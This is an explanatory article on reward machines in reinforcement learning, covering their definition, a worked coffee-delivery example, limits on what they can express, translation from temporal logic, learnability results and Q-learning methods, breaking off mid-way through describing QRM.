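# Reward machines: stating multi-step goals through event labels, and how those labels fail

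## What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that computes the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states, and it moves between them according to the input it reads. Each input is a label, which is a set of named facts or events, such as "the agent is at the coffee station", that are true at one time step. Because the automaton's state depends on earlier labels, the reward can too. A designer can therefore reward an agent for doing several things in the right order, or for doing one thing while never doing another.

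Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith proposed reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Researchers have since applied them to robotics, planning and teams of agents. Much of that work assumes correct labels, which real sensors and image classifiers do not reliably produce.

### The reinforcement-learning terms

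The agent acts in an environment one step at a time. A state describes the environment at one step. In a grid world, it can be the square the agent is on. An action is a move the agent can make, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in every state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities the agent does not know beforehand, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative.

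The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, so an agent does better by reaching it sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

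An environment has the Markov property if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes this of both the environment and the reward. The reward for a step, written r(s, a, s′), may depend only on the state before it, the action and the state after it. Learning algorithms rely on this assumption. Q-learning, for example, keeps one estimate of future return for each pair of state and action, which is little use if the same action in the same state is worth 1 after one history and 0 after another.

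### Why coffee delivery needs a history

The usual example in this literature is an office on a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by stepping onto a coffee station, delivers it by stepping onto the office square, and breaks a decoration by stepping onto it. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for every other step.

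*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a successful walk. The agent starts at square (4, 6), steps left onto a coffee station at (3, 6), steps back, and goes down two squares to the office at (4, 4), earning a reward of 1. If the agent instead skipped the coffee and went straight down from (4, 6) to (4, 4), it would earn 0. The last step has the same starting square, action and destination in both walks, so no function of the form r(s, a, s′) can return 1 for one and 0 for the other. The reward is therefore non-Markovian.

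One could fix this by hand by adding "is carrying coffee" to the state description. In *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan point out that a Markovian reward for a task like this is hard to write without such task-specific changes to the states. A reward machine is a systematic way of making these changes.

The coffee reward is also sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every step. An agent that starts by moving at random gets no useful feedback until it happens to reach a coffee station and then the office, with no decoration on the way. More frequent rewards do not necessarily help, though. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) object that "sparse" describes only how often a reward arrives and ignores what it rewards. They trained agents to find and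 remember an invisible path. With a reward only at the end, agents using one type of memory network (RetNet) succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a small reward for each step of progress along the path raised this to 75%. Adding an equally frequent reward for re-entering squares the agent already knew lowered it to 7%.

### The definition

The fuller account of reward machines is Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, which appeared as a journal article in 2022. A designer first chooses a finite set P of propositions, the yes-or-no facts that matter to the task. A label is the subset of P that is true at one step, and 2^P stands for the set of all possible labels. A reward machine is then a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

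- U is a finite set of machine states, which record how far the task has progressed.
- u₀ is the machine state at the start.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, in which the machine stops.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function. Given the current machine state and a label, it returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward function. To each machine state in U it assigns an ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′).

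In the last item, the machine outputs a function instead of a number, so the reward can depend on details that no label carries. In one experiment, a simulated running robot receives 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step for applying large forces to its joints, which depends on the exact action. Most tasks don't need this. A *simple* reward machine, like the one in the coffee example, has δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives one number for each combination of machine state and label. F can also be empty, which suits tasks that never end.

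The tuple does not refer to the environment. The labelling function L : S × A × S → 2^P connects the two, where S is the set of environment states and A the set of actions. It takes one step (s, a, s′) and returns the correct label. In the 2018 paper, L used only the resulting state, which is enough for an office where every event depends on location. For the mining robot in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), L must also depend on the action, because the proposition "gold" becomes true when the robot digs in a square that holds gold, not when it merely stands on one.

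Parac and colleagues also require the label trace, the sequence of labels that an episode produces, to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. L is correct by definition, but the labeller, the device or model that estimates the label in practice, can make mistakes.

### The machine for coffee delivery

Three propositions are enough: *coffee*, *office* and *decoration*. The machine has two ordinary states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (carrying coffee), and two terminal states, labelled "delivered" and "failed" in the table.

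| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u₀ | *decoration* | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | *coffee* and not *decoration* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither *coffee* nor *decoration* | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | *decoration* | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | *office* and not *decoration* | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | neither *office* nor *decoration* | u₁ | 0 |

For each machine state, the conditions cover every possible label and never overlap, as they must for δᵤ to be a function. The 2018 version of the machine differs only in giving a reward of 1 from u₁ whenever *office* is true, whatever else the label contains. With correct labels, the two versions behave identically on the grid, because no square is both the office and a decoration. If the labeller falsely reports a decoration on the office square, the agent loses its reward under the table above but still receives it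 under the 2018 version.

The successful walk runs through the table as follows. The label for the starting square comes first.

| Move | Label | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start at (4, 6) | { } | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| left to (3, 6) | {*coffee*} | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| right to (4, 6) | { } | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| down to (4, 5) | { } | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| down to (4, 4) | {*office*} | u₁ | delivered | 1 |

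The reward comes with the fourth move, so with γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A careless route might produce the label trace { }, {*coffee*}, { }, {*decoration*}. The first empty label leaves the machine in u₀, *coffee* moves it to u₁, and the next empty label keeps it there. *Decoration* then sends it to "failed", which ends the episode with a reward of 0, so the agent earns nothing for the half of the task it completed.

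The walk straight down to the office also earns nothing, but the agent can still go back for the coffee. The trace is { }, { }, {*office*}, and in u₀ the label {*office*} falls under "neither *coffee* nor *decoration*", so the machine stays in u₀. Parac and colleagues call such a trace incomplete, and the trace with the broken decoration a dead end. They give dead ends a reward of −1, and Alechina and Logan give them −∞. With a reward of 0, as here, an agent that breaks a decoration loses only its chance of earning the reward of 1.

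### Pairing the two states

The two walks reached the office by the same last step, but the machine state was u₁ in one and u₀ in the other. The agent can distinguish them if it chooses actions based on the product state, which is the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state. The rewards then no longer conflict, because moving down from ⟨(4, 5), u₁⟩ always earns 1 and moving down from ⟨(4, 5), u₀⟩ always earns 0.

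The argument holds for any reward machine. Suppose the agent is in ⟨s, u⟩ and takes action a. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends on s and a alone. The labelling function turns the step into a label, and the transition function turns u and that label into the next machine state. Nothing earlier enters at any point. As long as the machine has not stopped,

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

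and the reward of a simple machine is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). This is an ordinary Markov decision process over product states. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original problem. Standard algorithms therefore apply without modification, and an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy in a Markov decision process will find it here.

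Such a policy has the form π(a | s, u). At square (4, 6), the best move is left, towards the coffee, when the machine state is u₀, and down when it is u₁. With 108 squares and two non-terminal machine states, there are only 216 product states. An agent that instead conditioned on everything it had done would face more than a million possible action sequences after ten moves. However, a finite number of machine states can distinguish only those histories that regular expressions can describe.

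### Why show the machine to the agent

Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as a black box. The agent sees the reward for each step but not the rule that produced it. It is reasonable for the agent not to know the environment's transition probabilities, because often nobody does. Toro Icarte and colleagues argued in 2018 that the reward is different. Artificial agents do not perceive rewards in the world, so "someone must program" them, even for a robot in a real building. Since the program already exists, the agent may as well have access to it.

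A learning algorithm with access to the reward machine for coffee delivery can use the fact that the task has two stages, separated by *coffee*. This lets it learn from experience that would otherwise teach it little. For example, an agent that wanders into the office without coffee learns a route it will need later.

Earlier work specified tasks as fixed sequences of subgoals or as formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and derived rewards from those. A reward machine defines the reward directly, and it can branch and loop. In one of the 2018 examples, the task is to get coffee and mail in either order. Another gives a reward of 1 for each round of the locations A, B, C and D. The format does not ensure that the designer's choices are correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that a designer may still forget to penalise an undesirable side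 effect, and that reward machines in general do not address this.

### Where the labels enter

The same article assumes that the event detectors behind the labelling function work perfectly, and calls this unrealistic for many real problems. It adds that if a detector fails with some known probability, it is unclear what the next machine state should be. How much this matters depends on what the labels are used for. They can determine the training reward, maintain the agent's memory of its progress, and trigger extra guiding rewards, and a designer need not use the same labeller for all three.

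When labels determine the training reward, an error in them changes the task. If a faulty labeller outputs *office* on another square, the machine gives a reward of 1 there, and the agent learns to carry coffee to the wrong place. Li and colleagues distinguish this use of labels from the others. In their framework, the correct labels determine the reward during training, but the agent cannot see them, and they are not needed after training.

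The machine state also serves as the agent's memory, and a policy of the form π(a | s, u) needs it at every step, after training as well as during it. Memory matters most when the agent cannot see everything at once. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the machine state records that a cookie is in room 1, which the agent's current view may no longer show. That record comes from the labelling function, so a wrong label leaves the task unchanged but makes the machine state record the wrong stage of it. The mining robot of Li and colleagues, for example, cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. If it digs at a square that it believes holds gold with probability 0.6, and the square holds pyrite, a tracker that counts any probability above one half as a yes will record that the robot has gold. A robot that relies on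 the tracker will then carry its pyrite to the depot and earn nothing. The tracker also computes each machine state from the previous one, so the mistake carries forward.

Guiding rewards can help when reward is sparse, but carelessly chosen ones can distort the task even if every label is correct. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The safe form of reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward, where the potential function Φ assigns a number to every state. Over an episode these terms cancel except for a constant, so the best policy remains the best. With a reward machine, Φ can assign a number to each machine state, and the labels then determine when the guidance arrives. A wrong label produces guidance at the wrong moment, which can slow learning. The terms still cancel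 if the potential at the end of the episode is always the same, so mistimed guidance does not by itself change which policy is best.

Parac and colleagues combine the three uses in a way that shows they can be separated. Their agent uses noisy labels to compute a belief, a probability distribution over machine states, which serves as memory and is also used for shaping. The training reward depends on whether the episode ended in success or failure, which they treat as certain on the grounds that a human supervisor could judge it.

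## Theory: which goals a reward machine can and cannot express

A reward machine's only record of the past is its current machine state, and it has a fixed number of machine states. Even when every label is correct, it can distinguish two histories only if they leave it in different machine states.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, because it can stay in that state and output the same function r(s, a, s′) at every step. With several states, the reward can also depend on history, as long as a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the histories that lead to different rewards. A regular expression is a pattern for sequences, built by placing symbols one after another, offering alternatives, or repeating a part any number of times. For coffee delivery, the pattern is any number of labels with neither *coffee* nor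 *decoration*, then one with *coffee*, then any number with neither *office* nor *decoration*, then one with *office*. By a standard theorem, regular expressions describe exactly the sets of sequences that a deterministic finite automaton can recognise. Such an automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. A reward machine reads labels the same way but outputs a reward at every step.

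A reward machine therefore cannot count without a limit. Suppose the agent should return exactly as many cups as it took, and the machine has ten states. There are eleven counts from zero to ten, so at least two of them, say three and seven, leave the machine in the same state. It then gives the same rewards for returning three cups, whether the agent took three or seven. Adding states only raises the number of cups at which this happens.

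A reward machine can easily count to a fixed number. McIlraith's (2021) slides, *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, start from a short program that rewards visits to A, B, C and D in order. The program stores its progress in a variable that runs from 0 to 3, and the equivalent reward machine has four states, one for each value. Similarly, if an episode lasts at most 100 steps, a machine needs at most 101 states to count them. In bounded episodes, the limit on counting is therefore the number of states, though no number of states helps if the labels leave out the event to be counted.

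### Four basic machines

The table gives one machine for each of four common kinds of goal. If a label is not listed, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

| Goal | Machine states | Transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence: coffee, then the office | u₀ (start), u₁ (has coffee) | u₀ to u₁ on *coffee*; u₁ to "done" on *office*, reward 1 |
| Either order: coffee and mail, then the office | u₀ (neither), u₁ (coffee), u₂ (mail), u₃ (both) | u₀ to u₁ and u₂ to u₃ on *coffee*; u₀ to u₂ and u₁ to u₃ on *mail*; u₃ to "done" on *office*, reward 1 |
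| Loop: patrol A, B, C, D | u₀, u₁, u₂, u₃ | u₀ to u₁ on *A*; u₁ to u₂ on *B*; u₂ to u₃ on *C*; u₃ to u₀ on *D*, reward 1 |
| Prohibition: never break a decoration | u₀ | u₀ to "failed" on *decoration*, reward −1 |

The loop has no terminal state, so the agent can earn its reward again on every round. The prohibition needs a penalty because it has nothing to reward. To add the prohibition to one of the other machines, a designer gives each state of that machine a transition to "failed" on *decoration*, as in the coffee machine, and can leave out the penalty.

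The number of states a goal needs also depends on the vocabulary. One of McIlraith's examples is a household robot that must not vacuum while someone is sleeping. If the label contains *sleeping* at every step while someone sleeps, the machine needs only one state. If the label marks only the moments when someone falls asleep or wakes up, the machine needs a second state to record which happened last.

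### From temporal logic to reward machines

Rewards that depend on an agent's history are older than reward machines. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached rewards to formulas about the past, such as "the agent is at the office now and was at the coffee station earlier". They wrote these formulas in a past-tense version of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli had introduced to computer science in 1977 for checking that systems behave as specified.

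LTL adds a few operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds now or at some later step, G φ that it holds from now on, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. Many standard reinforcement-learning tasks have short formulas. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G *up*, driving a car to the top of a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G *up*.

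LTL formulas describe infinite traces. Later researchers who used temporal logic for rewards often chose LTLf, which has the same operators but interprets them over finite traces. This suits rewards because the agent's trace so far is always finite when it receives a reward.

In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common form for all such languages, because each language would otherwise need its own learning algorithm. A designer pairs each formula with a reward. Software turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, then combines the automata into one reward machine. The machine runs the automata in parallel and, at each step, adds up the rewards of those in an accepting state after that step. The method accepts LTLf, past-tense LTL, regular expressions and parts of the programming language Golog.

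These languages differ in what they can express. LTLf cannot express that the agent has visited the office an even number of times, although a two-state machine can track this by switching states on each visit. Regular expressions can express it, as can linear dynamic logic on finite traces, an extension of LTLf that Camacho and colleagues also include.

### Translating a formula by hand

Coffee delivery without breakages is the formula

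F(*coffee* ∧ F *office*) ∧ G ¬*decoration*.

One way to build the automaton is to work out, after each label, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Two rules are enough for this: F φ holds now if φ holds now or F φ holds from the next step, and G φ holds now if φ holds now and G φ holds from the next step.

If the first label is {*coffee*}, the first half of F(*coffee* ∧ F *office*) is done and F *office* remains. The agent could also ignore this coffee and start again, but that would also require visiting the office, so F *office* covers both cases. Every label gives one of four remainders, which become the states of the automaton.

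| State | What remains | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q₀ | F(*coffee* ∧ F *office*) ∧ G ¬*decoration* | q₃ on *decoration*; otherwise q₂ on *coffee* with *office*, q₁ on *coffee* alone, q₀ on anything else |
| q₁ | F *office* ∧ G ¬*decoration* | q₃ on *decoration*; otherwise q₂ on *office*, q₁ on anything else |
| q₂ | G ¬*decoration* | q₃ on *decoration*; otherwise q₂ |
| q₃ | nothing can satisfy the formula any more | q₃ |

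A trace that ends in q₂ satisfies the formula, so q₂ is the accepting state. The automaton stays in q₂ after the delivery, so a reward of 1 on every step into q₂ would wrongly give the agent another 1 at each further step. Camacho and colleagues avoid this by adding a clause to the formula that allows an agent with coffee to be at the office only at the last step of the trace. Ending the episode at q₂ also works, and it gives the coffee machine from before, with q₂ as "delivered" and q₃ as "failed".

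The translated and handwritten machines differ only when a label contains both *coffee* and *office*. The translated machine counts this as a delivery at once, because F includes the present step, while the handwritten machine only moves to u₁. This never happens with correct labels, since no square is both a coffee station and the office. But if a labeller wrongly reports coffee at the office, the translated machine immediately rewards an agent that arrived without coffee.

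### How large the machine can become

Camacho and colleagues give a worst-case number of states that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, meaning an exponential of an exponential. Even simple formulas can require many states. "Collect each of these ten things, in any order" is ten short clauses of the form F *item* joined by "and". The automaton has to track which of the ten the agent already has, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. On the office grid of 108 squares, that makes 110,592 product states, against 216 for coffee delivery. Combining separate reward formulas can also multiply their state counts, so three automata with 4, 5 and 6 states can produce a reward machine with 120.

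Camacho and colleagues reply that the available translation tools work well in practice. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, object that translation typically produces large automata in which the original task is hard to recognise. Reward machines produced this way would lose one of their attractions, that a person can read them.

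### Goals without a deadline

A finite part of a trace often cannot show whether an LTL formula holds. If the goal is F *goal* and the agent has not arrived after a million steps, it may still arrive later. Camacho and colleagues therefore translate only the formulas of full LTL that a finite trace can fulfil, such as F *goal*, or break, such as G *up*. A finite trace can do neither for G F *office* ("visit the office infinitely often"), so they do not translate it.

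The missing deadline also affects learning. Under the usual standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The amount of experience it needs may depend on ε, δ, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is met. "*a* holds for the first two steps" meets this condition, but F *goal*, G *up* and the coffee formula do not.

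Their argument uses two environments that look almost the same. The agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g. The other leads to a trap with the same probability p. In the second environment the two actions have swapped roles. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, however small p is. But an agent that has not yet left g has no evidence about which action is right and can only guess. From this Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples,

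N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 161 samples for p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The bound grows without limit as p shrinks, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every environment. In the paper's experiments on this example, existing LTL learning algorithms needed many more samples as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety goals as a class. Their reason is similar. If an action has even a tiny chance of leading out of the safe region, an agent that repeats it forever will almost certainly leave eventually, yet a finite sample may not include a single exit.

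These results concern guarantees that hold in every environment, so an algorithm may still do well in a particular one. Yang and colleagues list several ways to recover a guarantee by asking for less. A designer who knows the smallest transition probability can use it to bound the experience needed. An algorithm can also report how good its policy is known to be, though in the worst case the report gives no information. A third option is to give the goal a deadline. "Deliver the coffee within 100 steps" is learnable, and if success earns a single reward of 1 with no discounting, the expected return equals the probability of meeting the deadline.

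A deadline causes a separate problem when the goal is about lasting behaviour. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that on finite traces, G F p ("p again and again") and F G p ("p permanently, from some point on") both reduce to "p at the last step".

### Discounting as a reply

The other common reply is to discount rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that simple reward machines with discounted reward are PAC-learnable, and identified uniform continuity as the property responsible. A goal is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For a reward machine with rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step H adds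 at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, H = 66 is enough. F *goal* has no such H, because two traces can agree for any number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

The logic can also include discounting. In the discounted LTL that Alur, Bastani and colleagues study, each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. F p has the value λⁿ if p first becomes true after n steps, and G p has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps. If all operators share one λ, some reward machine gives a discounted return equal to the formula's value. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

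| Goal language | Memory the best policy needs | Computing it from known probabilities | PAC learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward machine, discounted reward | finite | possible | possible |
| LTL | finite | possible | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, one λ | finite | possible | possible |
| Discounted LTL, several λ | sometimes infinite | open in 2023 | possible |

Discounting can change what a formula means. In ordinary LTL, "p always holds, and p fails at some point" is a contradiction, so every policy satisfies it with probability 0. In discounted LTL, the value of an "and" is the smaller of the values of its two parts. If p holds for n steps and then fails, those values are 1 − λⁿ for "p always holds" and λⁿ for "p fails at some point". With λ = 0.99, an agent that controls when p fails does best by keeping p true for 69 steps and then making it false, which earns a value of about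 0.5.

### Discounted reward is not the probability of success

The same thing happens with an ordinary reward machine. Suppose an agent can take a safe route and always deliver the coffee on the tenth step, or take a shortcut and deliver it on the fourth step 60% of the time and otherwise fail. The reward is 1 on delivery and γ = 0.9.

- Safe route: 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387
- Short cut: 0.6 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.437

The best policy takes the short cut and fails in two episodes out of five, although the agent could have succeeded every time. The labels and the machine are both correct, but if the designer wanted reliable delivery, the discount factor has changed the goal.

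Here the safe route is better for any γ above about 0.918, but only if it isn't too long. With γ = 0.99, the short cut is better again once the safe route is at least 51 steps longer than the short cut. A penalty for failure has a similar limit. If the short cut fails by breaking a decoration on the fourth step, and this earns a reward of −1, the short cut's value falls to about 0.146 and the ten-step safe route is better at γ = 0.9. A 20-step safe route, worth 0.135, is still worse than the short cut.

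Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved that no choice of rewards and discount factor avoids this in general. For the goal of eventually reaching a target, they constructed a set of states, actions and labels in which every discounted reward machine makes some wrong policy optimal for some transition probabilities. Any machine suited to the goal must give a higher return for arriving at once than for never arriving. The transition probabilities can then make the certain route so slow that its return is close to that of never arriving, and the quick route only slightly risky, so that the quick route has the higher return. The proof does not depend on the machine being finite, so a larger machine would not help.

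Averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, preserves this goal. The machine gives 1 at every step after the agent has reached the target, so the long-run average equals the probability of reaching it. However, the PAC guarantee is lost because the average depends on events arbitrarily far in the future. Averaging also fails for goals that require visiting a target "infinitely often". Alur, Bansal and colleagues show that no single machine reading only labels can express such a goal correctly in every environment, because a risky route to frequent visits will sometimes earn a higher average reward than a certain route to rare ones.

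*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead chooses rewards and discount factors to fit the formula. It uses two discount factors, and if they are close enough to 1, maximising the discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. How close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the designer cannot be sure that the chosen factors express the intended goal. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for any fixed factors, the agent can learn the resulting goal with a guarantee, whether or not it is the intended one.

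In practice a high discount factor is often good enough, especially when all sensible routes are about the same length. But a return of 0.4 could come from a policy that always succeeds but takes a long time, or from one that is quick but often fails, so an experiment on reliability should report the success rate as well as the return.

### Which failures of Markovian reward a machine repairs

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

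For example, a Markovian reward cannot express the goal of always moving in the same direction, whichever it is. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every square, so a policy that goes left in some squares and right in others is optimal too. A reward machine can express this goal if the labels name the direction of each move. The first move sends the machine to one of four states, one for each direction, and that state gives −1 for a move in any other direction. A reward machine can also reproduce an ordering of trajectories of fixed length, if the labels distinguish them. It can record the whole trajectory and base the last reward on its rank, but this requires a very large number of states.

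Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, find that Markovian rewards cannot express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal tasks. A reward machine helps less with these tasks.

Suppose an agent can serve either office A or office B in each episode, and its goal is to make the lower of the two offices' average deliveries as high as possible. Always choosing one office leaves the other with nothing. Tossing a coin is better because each office gets half the deliveries on average. But under any reward that depends only on what happens within an episode, even one that remembers the whole episode, the expected return from tossing a coin is the average of the expected returns from always choosing A and always choosing B. It therefore can't be higher than both.

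A reward machine can express some risk-sensitive goals. For example, to express the goal of maximising the chance of at least three deliveries in an episode, it can count deliveries and give a single reward at the third. It cannot express a preference for low variance, by the same averaging argument. If two policies with different but certain outcomes are both optimal, a coin toss between them is also optimal, even though its outcome varies.

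A reward machine cannot directly express modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as always remaining able to return to its starting square, because a label trace contains only what did happen. A designer could add a proposition *return possible*, but someone would then have to work out from the transition probabilities when it is true, which moves the difficulty into the labelling function.

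### More memory and richer events

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that rewards that regular expressions cannot describe require an external memory. The next step up in the standard hierarchy of automata, shown in McIlraith's slides, is the pushdown automaton, which has a stack, a store where the last item added is the first removed. A pushdown reward machine can solve the earlier cup problem. It adds a mark for each cup the agent takes, removes one for each cup it returns, and gives the reward when the stack is empty. But the agent's policy may have to depend on the stack's contents as well as the machine state, and the number of possible contents is unlimited.

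First-order events add variables and words such as "every" and "some", so a transition can depend on whether every gem on the ground is in the agent's bag. For a fixed, finite set of gems, they don't let a machine express any new goals, because a designer could list all the gems, and Camacho and colleagues treat the two ways of writing the vocabulary as equivalent. First-order events are shorter to write, though, and the same machine works for three gems or thirty.

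Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use signal temporal logic to extend the events to real-valued signals, such as speed or distance. Its formulas compare a signal with a threshold over an interval of time, so "the distance to the nearest car has stayed above 10 metres for the last 3 seconds" can be a single proposition. Each formula has a degree of satisfaction, called its robustness. For "distance above 10" it is the distance minus 10, and for two conditions joined by "and" it is the smaller of the two values. A transition can require a minimum robustness, so the machine can distinguish barely meeting a condition from meeting it comfortably.

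The labelling function then holds part of the memory, because its output depends on several past steps instead of one. The product state ⟨s, u⟩ may no longer be enough to predict the next label, since two agents with the same current distance and machine state may have kept that distance for different lengths of time. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore prefer formulas that cover short intervals and suggest adding the formulas' robustness values to the agent's observations.

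## Theory: how an agent learns from a reward machine

An agent can learn from a reward machine with any standard algorithm because the reward is Markovian over product states. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat this as the baseline and add three methods that also use the machine's transition and reward functions: counterfactual updates, a hierarchical method and automated reward shaping. All four methods assume that the labels are correct.

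### Q-learning on product states

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry Q(s, u, a) for each product state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acting as well as possible from then on. Suppose the agent takes the action, the environment moves to s′, the machine moves to u′, and the reward is r. The algorithm then updates one entry:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a))

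The target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′), and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards it. If the step ends the episode, the target is just r. The agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry.

In the coffee task, suppose every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first delivery changes only the entry for the last move, which is down from ⟨(4, 5), u₁⟩, and raises it to 0.5. On the second delivery by the same route, the second-to-last move has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its entry rises to 0.225. The route has four moves, so the entry for the first move, left towards the coffee, doesn't rise above zero until the fourth delivery.

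Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate. For the four moves of the walk, those values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under these conditions, the table converges even if the agent follows a different policy from the one it is learning about. This is called off-policy learning, and counterfactual updates depend on it.

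### Counterfactual updates: CRM and QRM

An agent that reaches the office without coffee learns from the baseline only that this earns nothing. But the machine's rules are known, so the agent can also work out what the same move would have earned with coffee. After a step from s to s′, CRM computes one experience for every non-terminal machine state ū:

⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩

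It then applies the Q-learning update to each. For a machine that is not simple, the reward is δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′).

Suppose the agent has no coffee and moves down from (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4), with all entries still at 0. The label is {*office*}, and CRM makes two updates.

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | Entry for "down" at (4, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u₀ (the real one) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | stays at 0 |
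| u₁ (counterfactual) | delivered | 1 | 1 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

If the agent later walks down from (4, 6) to the office, still without coffee, the u₁ entry for the first move rises to 0.225 and the entry for the second rises to 0.75. The agent has never made a delivery, but once it finds coffee and returns to (4, 6), the values in its table already lead it toward the office.

These imagined experiences are valid because, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* points out, the machine does not affect the environment, so an agent with coffee would have reached (4, 4) with the same probability.

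Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning applies directly because each counterfactual experience occurs with the probability p(s′ | s, a) that it has in the product process. The updates after one step are correlated because they share the same s′, but each Q-table entry still receives targets with the right distribution.

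The earlier version of the method is Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. It keeps a separate table Qᵤ for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

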